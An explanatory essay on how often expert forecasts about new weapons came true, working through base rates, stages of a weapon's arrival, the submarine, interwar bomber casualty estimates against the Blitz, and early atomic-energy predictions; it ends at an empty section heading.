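# How often experts have been right about new weapons

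## What it means for a weapon forecast to come true

A weapon forecast is a prediction that a new means of fighting will exist or will change how wars go. Scientists, military officers and government officials made many such forecasts in the twentieth century. Some were about weapons that armed forces later used, such as the bomber and the atomic bomb. Others were about ideas like man-made hurricanes, which nobody has produced. Experts also dismissed a few weapons that later appeared. People now make similar forecasts about artificial intelligence, which is one reason to ask how often the old ones were right.

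Getting to a number takes some decisions about what to count, and the answer moves a lot with those decisions.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often something happens in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. It gives a starting estimate for a new case, before anyone weighs the details. In an invented example, experts forecast 40 new weapons and 10 of them arrived, so the base rate is 25%. Someone who hears another forecast and knows nothing else about it should start by giving it about a one in four chance of coming true.

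Now suppose that engineers already had a working prototype for 12 of the 40 weapons at the time of the forecast, and that 8 of those 12 arrived. Of the other 28, only 2 did. The base rate is 67% for weapons with a prototype and 7% for weapons without one. The estimate for a new weapon therefore depends heavily on which reference class the forecaster chooses from the same history. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases, and if it is too small, one or two unusual cases can determine the base rate.

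In a count like this, an expert is someone whose profession gives them knowledge of the weapon, the science behind it or the forces that would use it, such as a physicist, naval officer, intelligence analyst or navy minister. Novelists and newspapers do not qualify, though they often prompt experts to comment. Popular stories about experts' lack of foresight tend to blur this distinction. The journalist Weinberger (2008) points out in *Scary Things That Don't Exist* that the famous doubts about the Wright brothers came from a newspaper, and that the flight did not wholly surprise people who followed the field.

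A weapon counts as new if it works on a principle, or serves a purpose, that no armed force relied on at the time of the forecast. A gun with a slightly longer range does not count. Rothenberg (1968) made a similar distinction in *Identifying the Future Threat*, an article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. According to the article, analysts can generally predict minor improvements, which take five years or less, by extending what an enemy can already do, but developments 5 to 15 years away are hard to predict.

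### The four steps of arrival

"It came true" can mean several things, so it helps to put every weapon through the same four tests, the steps of arrival:

1. The weapon is physically possible.
2. Somebody built it.
3. An armed force fielded it, with enough copies and trained people to use it in war.
4. It had the effect that the forecaster described.

Suppose 30 of the 40 invented forecasts concern weapons that prove physically possible, 20 lead to a working weapon, 14 to a fielded one and 10 to the promised effect. Then the experts were right 75%, 50%, 35% or 25% of the time, depending on which step counts as the forecast coming true. The chance of passing all four steps is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the one before. Here that is 0.75 × 0.67 × 0.70 × 0.71, or about 0.25. Even a weapon with an 80% chance at every step has only a 41% chance of passing all four.

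A forecast can easily pass the first step and fail the last, because each step depends on different things. The first depends on the laws of nature, the second mostly on money and engineering, and the third on what else a military could buy. The fourth depends on whether a government dares to use the weapon and how the enemy responds. A physicist who is entirely right about the first step may have no special insight into the fourth.

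### The submarine, from Wells to 1917

In 1901 the novelist H. G. Wells published a long forecast of future war. He expected flying machines to dominate the battlefield, but he wrote that his imagination refused to see a submarine doing anything but "suffocate its crew and founder at sea". He thought the crew would breathe foul air, see almost nothing, and hit with their torpedoes about as often as a blindfolded man hits a charging elephant with a revolver. He granted submarines at most some use in harbours, rivers and narrow waters.

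Submarines already existed by then. A Confederate one, the *H. L. Hunley*, sank a Union warship off Charleston in 1864 but was lost with all hands in the same attack (Price, *Danger! Conan Doyle and the Submarine*, 1996), which gives some support to Wells's point about suffocation. The US Navy bought a more modern boat, the *Holland*, in April 1900 (Uhlig, *The Submarine, 1776-1918*, 2004). So the submarine had passed the first two steps before Wells's doubts appeared in print, and it passed the third over the next decade. When war came in 1914, Britain had 75 submarines, France 50 and Germany about 30, according to *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (2016), an entry in 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia of the First World War.

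The remaining question was what effect the weapon would have. In July 1914 *The Strand Magazine* published "Danger!", a story by Arthur Conan Doyle. In it a small country called Norland, facing a hopeless war with Britain, sends eight submarines to sink the ships that carry Britain's food. Within weeks the British are starving and make peace. The magazine printed comments from naval experts alongside the story, and Price reports that seven of them were retired admirals. Sir Compton Domville thought the idea "most improbable". The BBC's *Arthur Conan Doyle's eerie vision of the future of war* quotes two more. C. C. Penrose Fitzgerald did not think that "any civilized nation will torpedo unarmed and defenceless merchant ships", and William Hannam Henderson did not think that anyone would sink neutral ships.

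Fitzgerald and Henderson did not dispute that a submarine could do it; their objection was about conduct. The accepted rules of the time required a warship to stop a merchant ship, search it and provide for the crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine could hardly comply, because it had no men to spare for sailing a captured ship to port, had no room for prisoners and was in danger whenever it surfaced. One could conclude from this that submarines would leave merchant ships alone, or that a country under enough pressure would drop the rules, as Germany did on 4 February 1915, about seven months after the story appeared. An admiral is an expert on what a submarine can do at sea, but naval service gives no particular training in predicting whether a government in a long war will go on obeying the rules.

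The experts also did not all agree. Lord Fisher, a former head of the Royal Navy, wrote a memorandum early in 1914 that went privately to the prime minister and to Winston Churchill, then the navy minister. In Hansard (1918), the record of parliamentary debates, two members ask about the memorandum and describe it as a warning that submarines would threaten British trade. The history blog Roads to the Great War (2016) quotes Churchill's reply to Fisher, in which he said he did not believe that a "civilized power" would ever do this.

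The German submarine campaign of 1917 is a good test of the fourth step, because the German navy had forecast its effect in numbers. At the end of 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month for six months would force Britain to surrender, as 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare* describes. The campaign opened on 1 February 1917. On German figures, losses over the next six months averaged about 636,000 tons a month, peaking at 860,334 in April; on British figures the average was about 621,000. These totals include neutral ships, so the margin over Holtzendorff's target is smaller than it looks. The submarines roughly met the target, but Britain did not surrender. The British navy began to gather merchant ships into escorted convoys, which were harder to find and dangerous to attack, and the campaign helped to bring the United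 States into the war against Germany.

Whether "Danger!" came true depends on which of its predictions counts as the forecast. Submarines did sink merchant ships without warning, including neutral ones, but they did not starve Britain into making peace, although Price says that food stocks were down to six weeks' supply by April 1917. Price also finds that the story has too few submarines and that Britain collapses too quickly. Conan Doyle had been more careful in an essay of February 1913, which was the better forecast but is less well remembered. In the essay, he could not imagine submarines cutting off most of Britain's supplies, and he expected higher prices and some privation.

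### False alarms, misses and the hit rate

A false alarm is a weapon that experts forecast but that did not arrive. A miss is a weapon that arrived although experts had dismissed it or had not thought of it. The same weapon can be both. Shortly before the First World War, Admiral Sir Percy Scott argued that the submarine had made surface warships useless, a view that The Dominion's *Battleship v. Submarine* (1914) called startling. Lord Sydenham called it a "fantastic dream", according to *Naval Warfare*, a cabled newspaper report of that June. The sceptics were right about warships. A German submarine sank three obsolete British cruisers in September 1914, but according to 1914-1918-online, submarines were mostly too fragile on the surface and too slow below it to do much against modern warships. Within a few weeks, British admirals had raised a false alarm about the submarine's threat to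 battleships and missed its threat to merchant ships. The miss was only partial, because Fisher had warned of attacks on merchant ships in his memorandum.

The hit rate is the share of forecast weapons that arrived. It leaves misses out altogether. Take the 40 invented forecasts again, and imagine two histories that differ only in how many weapons arrived without a forecast:

| | Few misses | Many misses |
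|---|---|---|
| Forecast, and arrived | 10 | 10 |
| Forecast, did not arrive (false alarms) | 30 | 30 |
| Arrived without a forecast (misses) | 2 | 40 |
| Hit rate | 25% | 25% |
| Share of arriving weapons that experts foresaw | 83% | 20% |

The hit rate is the same in both columns, but the experts foresaw nearly everything in one and very little in the other. A low hit rate is a reason to doubt a particular forecast, but not a reason to feel safe from surprises. Likewise, a published accuracy rate for a list of forecasts doesn't show how much the forecasters missed, because the list includes only what somebody thought of.

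Forecasters who state probabilities can also be checked for calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match outcomes. If a forecaster gives 20 different weapons a 10% chance each, about 2 should arrive. If 8 arrive, the forecaster was far too doubtful. A single forecast isn't enough to judge calibration, because things with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Domville called one event "most improbable" without giving a number, so nobody can say whether he was badly calibrated or unlucky.

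### Why the record is hard to count

Selection bias is the error of counting cases that people remember because they were striking. Weinberger describes a seminar on space weapons at which a television reporter asked how a scientist could say that a missile defence system would never work, when experts had so often been wrong. She writes that people who argue this way draw on a few examples, such as Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy, and then treat every development as equally possible. She similarly complains that everyone remembers the surprise of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, but few remember the mistaken warnings of other Soviet breakthroughs that followed it. The bias can also run the other way, since a failed death ray is more memorable than a dull forecast that came true on time. The submarine is famous because the admirals were so wrong about it, so it is useful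 for explaining the four steps but nearly worthless as evidence of how often admirals are wrong. The best protection is to start from a list fixed before the outcomes were known.

Many forecasts also lack a date. Weinberger notes that headlines had been announcing the arrival of laser weapons since the 1970s. An undated forecast can never be proved false, because the weapon could still arrive later. The number of years between a forecast and the date it is about is its horizon, and a forecast with a stated horizon can be checked. Wells gave one for the aeroplane, which he thought would fly successfully "very probably before 1950". The Wright brothers flew in 1903, so he was right but far too cautious. Conan Doyle gave no date for the events of "Danger!". When the German blockade began in February 1915, he was not much alarmed. The headlines of The New York Times' *Doyle Doesn't Fear Submarine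 Raids* (1915) give his view that the Germans might have succeeded with five more years. The worst month of the submarine campaign came a little over two years after the blockade began.

Some warnings prevent what they warn of. If a government heeds a warning and blunts the weapon, the forecast looks like a false alarm in a simple count, although the forecaster may have been right about everything except the response. Conan Doyle said that he wrote the story to show the public a danger and how to avoid it, chiefly by growing more food and digging a railway tunnel under the Channel. The tunnel did not open until 1994, so his warning can hardly have prevented what he forecast. The British did undermine Holtzendorff's forecast, by changing how their ships sailed. A forecast may also help to bring about what it predicts. German newspapers claimed in 1915 that "Danger!" had given Germany the plan,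 though Conan Doyle's biographer Daniel Stashower, cited by the BBC, thought it unlikely that the story had given the enemy any advantage.

Dividing a weapon's arrival into steps narrows this problem somewhat. A warning can lead people to cancel a weapon, ban it or defend against it, and any of these could explain a failure at the second, third or fourth step. But a warning cannot make a weapon physically impossible, so if the weapon failed at the first step, the forecaster was wrong.

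### Forecasting forward and backward

Rothenberg described two ways for American analysts to forecast Soviet weapons early enough to respond. A new system took 10 to 15 years to go from research to use. Scientists often published freely at first, then stopped as the military use became clear. New evidence appeared only when testing began, which left little time to respond, so forecasts were hardest to make when they would have been most useful.

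One method, which Rothenberg called inductive, starts from current research. The analyst guesses which scientific advances are likely in the next few years, then asks what devices they would allow, what components those devices could form, what subsystems the components could form, and finally what weapon could result. The drawback is that the possibilities multiply at every level, because each advance has many possible uses and each use can combine with others. But of the two methods, only this one can identify a weapon nobody has asked for, and Rothenberg thought such weapons were the most likely to surprise.

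In the deductive method, the analyst works out what Soviet leaders want, what missions would serve those aims and what weapons would perform the missions, then breaks each weapon down into the research it requires. The analyst can also start by asking what would most damage America's own military plans. The resulting list of research is then compared with what Soviet laboratories are doing. This method is more manageable, but it assumes that the other side plans logically, and Rothenberg admitted that there was no real evidence that the Soviets did. He noted that many major American decisions did not follow such a procedure either.

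The two approaches fit forecasts about the submarine quite well. Wells reasoned forward from the machine, with its bad air and poor visibility, and underrated it. Conan Doyle reasoned backward from Britain's dependence on imported food and asked how an enemy would want to exploit it. He correctly predicted how submarines would be used but got the result wrong. This is roughly what one would expect, because knowing why someone would try a weapon helps little in predicting whether it will work.

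Rothenberg's agency chose the backward method for its first attempt. It hoped to estimate the percentage chance that the Soviets had decided to develop a certain weapon, and the year by which they could complete it. One could score such a forecast for calibration, but it would not cover whether anyone would field or use the weapon. Neither method covered breakthroughs, which are unpredictable by definition. Rothenberg wrote that attempts at credible long-range estimates over the previous decade and more had not consistently succeeded.

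## Forecasts of war by bomber, 1908 to 1945

Between the world wars, British officials made a calculation much like Holtzendorff's, except that the target was their own country. They multiplied the weight of bombs an enemy could drop by the number of people each ton would kill or injure, and concluded in 1937 that sixty days of bombing might kill 600,000 people. German attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole of the Second World War. The officials' working survives, so we can see which parts of the calculation were wrong and by how much.

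### How the idea of a knock-out blow arose

H. G. Wells had doubted submarines, but he took aircraft very seriously. In *The War in the Air*, Wells (1908) imagined a German airship fleet attacking New York. He wrote the novel in 1907, when most people had only heard rumours of the aeroplane. His airships can destroy almost anything below them but can hardly occupy or police a city that surrenders, so he expected air war to lead to social breakdown rather than victory.

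In a lecture in April 1914, Colonel Louis Jackson, an engineer, asked whether a flight of aeroplanes scattering incendiary bombs over a city would start more fires than the fire brigade could handle. In *The first knock-out blow?* (2006), a post on his blog Airminded, the historian Brett Holman gives this lecture as the earliest use he had found of "knock-out blow" for an attack from the air. The phrase came to mean a sudden mass bombardment of cities that would put a country out of a war within days or weeks. According to Holman's *The Next War in the Air* (2009), the knock-out blow theory became a consensus in the 1920s and almost an orthodoxy in the 1930s, and pacifists believed it as readily as militarists did.

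The best-known advocate of war by bomber was Giulio Douhet, an Italian general who had commanded his country's first aviation battalion and who published *The Command of the Air* in 1921. *Inflated by Air* (Corum, 1998) sets out a formula that formed part of his case. Douhet held that ten tons of bombs would destroy everything in a target 500 metres across. A bomber of the day could carry about two tons, so five aircraft would be enough, and Douhet doubled the number to be sure. On that reckoning, 500 bombers could destroy fifty such targets in a single flight.

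Douhet thought defence against bombers was hopeless. He argued that aircraft don't have to follow roads, so an attacker could be anywhere, and a defender would need enough fighters at every likely target to match the attacker's whole force. It would always be cheaper to build bombers and hit back. The Diplomat (2015) quotes his prediction of a "complete breakdown of the social structure" in the country under attack. He expected the people to rise up and demand peace before their army and navy had finished mobilising. Douhet had a formula for the damage to buildings but none for how civilians would behave. His evidence for that was a panic at Brescia, where a mourner at a funeral for air-raid victims mistook a bird for an enemy aeroplane.

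Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then in the cabinet as Lord President of the Council, brought the argument about defence to the British public on 10 November 1932, in a parliamentary debate on disarmament. In *A Fear for the Future* (Baldwin, 1932), he told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He reasoned that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a large town would have to watch sectors of tens or hundreds of cubic miles. In 100 cubic miles of cloud and fog, they would need an impossible number of aircraft to have much chance of catching the raiders. He said that no expert in Europe would claim otherwise, and that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed Britain's.

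Baldwin's famous sentence, "the bomber will always get through", was the safest forecast in his 1932 speech, since no air force in the coming war managed to stop every bomber. His forecast that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, with air power doing more of the damage than any other force, was much bolder. He predicted how countries would behave in war better than the admirals of 1914 had. He thought that a country facing defeat would use any weapon it had, whatever it had promised, so a ban on bombing civilians would not hold. He was right about the ban, but the same reasoning made gas raids on British cities likely, and none came.

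### Fifty casualties per ton

The numbers came from the Air Staff, the planning body of the Royal Air Force (RAF). In 1924, it reviewed sixteen German night raids on London in 1917 and 1918 and decided to assume fifty casualties per ton of bombs, a third of them deaths. *The Expected Attack*, the opening chapter of *Problems of Social Policy* (Titmuss, 1950), describes how the Air Staff reached these figures. The book is a volume of the official British history of the Second World War.

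In the next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss criticizes that figure. The raids killed 270 people and injured 818. The Air Staff divided the total of 1,088 by an estimated 21 tons of bombs, got 52 casualties per ton, and rounded it to 50. The official history of the air war later put the weight at about 24.5 tons, which gives a rate of about 45. Anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush to an air-raid shelter another 28. Without these, and with the higher tonnage, the rate falls to about 38. Luck affected even that figure a good deal, since one disaster at a printing works in Long Acre accounted for 123 casualties, and two of the sixteen raids for over 40% of the total.

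This was a very small reference class, and other choices would have given very different answers. Two daytime raids on London had caused 121 casualties per ton, while the rate for the whole country over the whole First World War was 16. The Air Staff had good reason to prefer a London figure, since it was mainly worried about London. But as Titmuss points out, no fixed rate could hold for long under heavy attack, because people would leave and later bombs would fall on a less crowded city.

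Late in 1938 the Home Office adopted a higher figure of 72 casualties per ton, based on Barcelona, where 42 tons of bombs had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties that March. About six months later it received data for almost the whole of the Spanish Civil War. In these data, the 730 tons dropped on Barcelona had caused 17.2 casualties per ton, roughly a quarter of the rate the Home Office was using. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the departments that needed this information received it.

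Estimates of tonnage grew quickly too. In 1922 Lord Balfour, then presiding over the government's main defence committee, spoke of 75 tons a day falling on London. In 1937 the Air Staff forecast that Germany would be able to drop 644 tons a day on Britain by April 1939. It started from 1,710 German bombers with a combined load of 2,250 tons a day, subtracted a third for attacks on France, then allowed for British defences, bad weather and accidents. It added that the Germans might try to drop as much as 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours.

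The sixty-day estimate, also from 1937, was 600,000 killed and 1.2 million injured. At fifty casualties per ton, that implies 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day. By then the figure of fifty, a rough guess from sixteen raids, had become a fixed assumption. Most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where it had come from, and the Ministry of Health was in no position to dispute the Air Staff's figures.

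### What the fear did before 1939

British officials planned for the heavy casualties that forecasters expected from bombing. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office found that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month, and considered mass burials instead. In April 1939 local authorities received a million burial forms.

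Titmuss found that the fear of panic rested on little except instinct. London's police commissioner asked for about 17,000 regular troops to control crowds fleeing the capital. In October 1938 eighteen psychiatric authorities told the Ministry of Health that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on the official estimates meant 3 to 4 million cases in six months. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona reported that the bombing there had not markedly increased acute mental illness, but by then most of the planning was well advanced.

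The fear led people to favour different defence policies. Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* (2008), the text of a talk by Holman, describes the RAF's official strategy as more or less Baldwin's, which was to build bombers and retaliate. One press article of the early 1930s, which Holman quotes in Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019), accepted that no real defence was possible and concluded that Britain needed a force large enough to make an attack unprofitable. Many people on the left preferred to abolish military aircraft, or to hand them to an international air force that would bomb any aggressor. Delegates at the Geneva disarmament conference seriously considered the international force, but governments would not give up so much control.

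During the Munich crisis of September 1938, when war with Germany over Czechoslovakia seemed close, the British government gave out gas masks and hundreds of thousands of people fled London. Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter" if they quarrelled with Hitler. He was a leading critic of those ministers, but official papers show that they did expect something similar. It is harder to say how much this fear contributed to the decision to give way at Munich, because the government had other reasons for caution, including worries about the economy.

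### Forecast against outcome

Germany began its mass raids on London in September 1940, a year after war broke out and a year later than expected. According to *Arithmetic of Stress*, the chapter in which Titmuss compares the forecasts with events, about 71,000 tons of bombs fell on the United Kingdom during the war. They killed about 60,000 civilians, seriously injured 86,000 and slightly injured 149,000, a total of 295,000 casualties compared with a forecast of 1.8 million.

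The planners underestimated the total tonnage but greatly overestimated the rate of bombing. The tonnage dropped over the whole war was about twice what the sixty-day estimate had implied. About 57,000 tons fell before the end of 1941, and even if all of it had fallen in the nine months of heavy raids from September 1940, the average would have been only about 210 tons a day.

| | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast too high by |
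|---|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs a day | 600 | 210 at most | about 3 times |
| Casualties per ton, large cities | 50 | 15 to 20 | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| Casualties per ton, whole country | 50 | about 4 | about 12 times |

The lower tonnage and the lower casualty rate multiply, so together they would have cut the forecast to between a seventh and a tenth if every bomb had fallen on a large city. The rest of the gap comes from bombs that fell on less crowded places. In London in early 1941, the rate ranged from about 3 casualties per ton in the emptiest districts to about 20 in the most crowded. At the average casualty rate for the whole country, sixty days of the heavy raids would have caused about 50,000 casualties. This rough estimate fits Holman's figure for the worst month, September 1940, when the bombing killed or seriously injured just over 16,000 people.

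Corum puts the error in the pre-war formulas at a factor of twenty, comparing the 17 to 20 deaths expected per ton with about one actual death per ton across Britain. But the formulas were about cities, and in large British cities a ton of high explosive dropped at night killed four or five people. A fairer estimate of the error in deaths per ton is a factor of about four.

The expected mass panic did not happen either. According to Corum, the government had planned to provide 750,000 hospital beds for air-raid casualties, but they never needed more than 6,000 at once.

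### The damage nobody planned for

By contrast, the planners underestimated the damage to houses. They expected a year of bombing to destroy at least 500,000 and substantially damage another 1 to 2 million. By May 1944 the bombs had put only about 175,000 beyond repair, but they had damaged roughly 3 million more. Titmuss warns that the 3 million includes some houses counted more than once, and suggests subtracting perhaps a quarter. He still concludes that each ton of bombs did more damage to housing than the planners had expected.

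In the built-up areas of London and other large cities, one ton of high explosive typically destroyed ten houses, made 25 temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged 80. As a result, 35 people lost their homes permanently and another 80 temporarily. By June 1941 about 2.25 million people had lost their homes at least temporarily. The authorities had prepared for huge numbers of dead, and the scale of homelessness surprised them. Titmuss thinks the evidence available before the war could have warned them.

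In June 1940 J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood, scientists advising the government on bomb damage, forecast what 500 bombers would do to a typical English town, using Coventry as their example. They too overlooked homelessness. According to a government-published history, the later raid on Coventry "exactly confirmed" their forecast of damage and casualties. But Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers took part, and that they dropped half the bombs the two scientists had assumed. If the results did match, the forecast had underestimated the effect of each bomb by half.

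### Why the forecast failed

Baldwin's argument depended on the defenders having to search for the bombers, and in 1932 they did. Observers could usually detect a raid only once it had crossed the coast, about 50 miles from London. According to Airminded, a bomber took around half an hour to cover that distance in the First World War but only about ten minutes by the Second. In the 1930s fighters had only five to ten minutes to spare after climbing to the bombers' height. Radar, which came out of a search for a death ray, could detect aircraft 120 miles out and gave 30 or 40 minutes' warning. Britain also had much better fighters by then, such as the Hurricane. A few officers had never accepted that defence was hopeless, among them Hugh Dowding, who commanded the fighters in 1940.

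The fighters beat the daylight offensive and helped to push the Germans into bombing by night. The bombers usually got through at night, so air defence can explain some of the shortfall in tonnage but very little of the error in casualties per ton. Day raids caused about 50% more casualties per ton than night raids, but the switch to night raids does not explain much of the error either, because the Air Staff had taken its multiplier from night raids.

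Shelters and evacuation saved lives. Shelters spread people out across a city, and in outer boroughs such as Hampstead, only a few miles from the centre, the casualty rate per thousand people was about a third of the rate in central ones. The government built shelters and organised evacuation because it feared the bomber, so some of the error in the forecasts arose because people heeded them. But before the war the Home Office already had the Barcelona figure of 17.2 casualties per ton, which was almost exactly what British cities went on to experience, so the forecast of 50 per ton was probably too high whatever Britain did.

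The planners also overestimated the German air force. The Air Staff had thought it could drop 3,500 tons of bombs on London on the first day of the war. The most that Germany claimed to have dropped on the city in one day was 1,184 tons, in April 1941, about a third as much.

### Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo

Later raids came closer to the earlier forecasts. In July 1943 the RAF dropped 4,644 tons of bombs on Hamburg and killed roughly 35,000 people, or about 7.5 per ton, by Corum's figures. At Dresden in February 1945, British and American aircraft dropped 3,431 tons and killed between 25,000 and 35,000 people, or 7 to 10 per ton. These rates are about twice those in British cities and about half what the Air Staff had assumed. The American fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed more people than the bombing of either German city.

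Fire caused many of the deaths in these raids, but the British multiplier covered only high explosive. Jackson's 1914 question about the fire brigade was closer to what happened at Hamburg than the Air Staff's formula. So was Churchill's 1934 warning to Parliament that incendiary bombs were the most dangerous form of air attack.

A large enough bomber force could therefore wreck a city in a night or two, much as Douhet had said, but the surrender he expected did not follow. Germany fought on for almost two years after Hamburg. The Allies aimed about 540,000 tons of bombs at German cities, more than seven times what fell on Britain. Those years of bombing killed between 422,000 and 500,000 civilians, fewer than British officials had expected to lose in sixty days. The bomber easily passed the first three steps of arrival, but it was a false alarm as a weapon that could end a war between major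 powers in a few weeks.

Japan is a harder case, partly because the counts differ so much. An American survey after the war estimated that conventional bombing had killed 210,000 people, or 1.3 per ton of bombs. The Japanese government's figure is 690,000, which would be 4.3 per ton. Corum distrusts the higher number because it comes from samples and polls and because he thinks Japan had a motive to exaggerate, though his own paper sets out to show that people overstate deaths from bombing. Japan surrendered without an invasion of its main islands, but only after two atomic bombs, so its surrender is weak evidence that Douhet was right about conventional bombs.

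## The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile

The atomic bomb is the standard example of experts getting a weapon wrong. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, called atomic energy moonshine, and twelve years later atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But physicists had been arguing about atomic energy for decades, and what they knew changed a great deal in that time, occasionally within a few weeks. A physicist asked about a bomb in 1941 was therefore drawing on very different knowledge from one asked in 1933.

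### Rutherford's "moonshine", 1933

Scientists knew early in the twentieth century that atoms held enormous energy. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that perhaps lacked only a detonator. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, collected nearly forty years of such remarks, which disagree widely. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would certainly gain control of atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century. J. B. S. Haldane, a British biochemist, expected it too, but only after travel to the moon. Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology, was convinced that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork". He also argued that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking up, and that they made up less than one per cent of all matter.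 Badash and colleagues point out that one per cent of what people can mine is still a great deal.

Ernest Rutherford ran the Cavendish Laboratory at Cambridge. In 1932 two of his colleagues, John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei, and newspapers began to promise boundless energy. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried. But only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus, so the machine used much more energy than it produced. Rutherford made this point at a meeting of the British Association on 11 September 1933.

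Accounts of what Rutherford said differ in ways that matter. Badash and colleagues quote him as dismissing anyone who thought atomic energy usable "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The Times report, reproduced in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, has no such qualification. Nature's account of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), called hopes of power from this source "the merest moonshine". In a biography published in 1939, Rutherford adds that people were not likely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent. The version Badash and colleagues quote was true in 1933, but the biography's version was a forecast with no end date, and it was wrong.

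Most of the best-informed people agreed with Rutherford. When the Associated Press asked American scientists, the Columbia physicist Isidor Rabi sided with him, while Ernest Lawrence in California thought the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship". According to a 1934 headline, Albert Einstein called the effort fruitless. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions.

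The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and played down atomic energy on purpose, to delay its development. Some evidence supports this. Around 1930 Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the government's main defence committee, that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. But in a lecture in January 1936 he said that the neutron opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a cheap way to produce slow neutrons in quantity. He would hardly have said this in public if he were trying to hide the danger. Badash and colleagues think he was probably just irritated by wild speculation, which seems more likely.

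### Szilard's idea, and the missing element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled stopping for a red light at Southampton Row and having the idea as he crossed. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. One split would lead to two, two to four, and after 80 rounds the number would pass a million billion billion. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, was well suited to this because it has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it.

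*Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, places this scene on the morning of 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke. Szilard gave no exact date, but according to Badash and colleagues, he first visited Rutherford and proposed a chain reaction using charged particles, which Rutherford could see was hopeless. Szilard told a friend that he had been thrown out of the office, and this reception may have led him to think of neutrons. If so, he did not refute Rutherford overnight, but it took him six months at most, since he began filing patent applications on the idea in March 1934.

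Szilard had not found an element that would sustain a chain reaction. His main candidate was beryllium, partly because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to have all 92 elements tested, but could not interest other physicists. One of them, Patrick Blackett, told him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. Szilard assigned his patent to the British navy to keep it secret. He had read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells has atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities in a war of 1956. Wells's date for the atomic bomb was about eleven years too late, and he had also been too cautious about the aeroplane.

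Szilard, who came closest to forecasting the bomb, even named uranium in his 1934 patent application as an element that could release energy by breaking up. But on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the navy to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same month, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, showed that uranium was the element he had been missing when they found that bombarding it with neutrons had produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy.

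### Fission and Fermi's ten per cent, 1939

Hahn wrote about the result to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden. Over Christmas, she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus must be splitting in two, a process Frisch named fission. Each split released about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts in an energetic chemical reaction. When Frisch told Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed that they had all been fools not to see it before.

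Scientists had been bombarding uranium with neutrons for about four years and had mostly mistaken the products for new, heavier elements. Badash and colleagues attribute the oversight to four decades of experience in which atoms had thrown off only small particles, so that no scientist was prepared to believe an atom could lose a large piece. The optimists had not foreseen fission either. They expected improvements to known processes, which the sceptics correctly said would never be a practical source of energy.

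The discovery of fission left open whether a chain reaction was possible, because each split also had to release new neutrons and nobody had yet looked for them. Szilard was sure enough of them to want the subject kept secret from Germany. By then he was in New York, where Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, was working at Columbia. Rabi passed on Szilard's request, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility of neutrons and so of a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked what "remote" meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it. People still tell the story as a warning, as in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site of a book about AI.

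That conversation took place around the start of February. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons, in an experiment that took one afternoon once they had the equipment. By April teams in Paris and New York had estimated the number released per fission at 3.5 and 2 (the correct figure is about 2.5). So Fermi's forecast was about a question that was easy to test and was settled within weeks. He quickly changed his mind, and on 2 December 1942 his team in Chicago started the first controlled chain reaction.

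Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi that meant playing down an unlikely result until there was evidence, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They could have agreed that the chance was ten per cent and still disagreed about secrecy.

Other physicists were just as uncertain that winter. Robert Oppenheimer, in California, offered a proof that fission was impossible, but a few hours later he saw the evidence on a colleague's instrument, and he was soon talking about bombs. Frisch at first doubted that a chain reaction was possible, because uranium deposits in the ground had evidently not exploded.

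### Why the critical mass mattered

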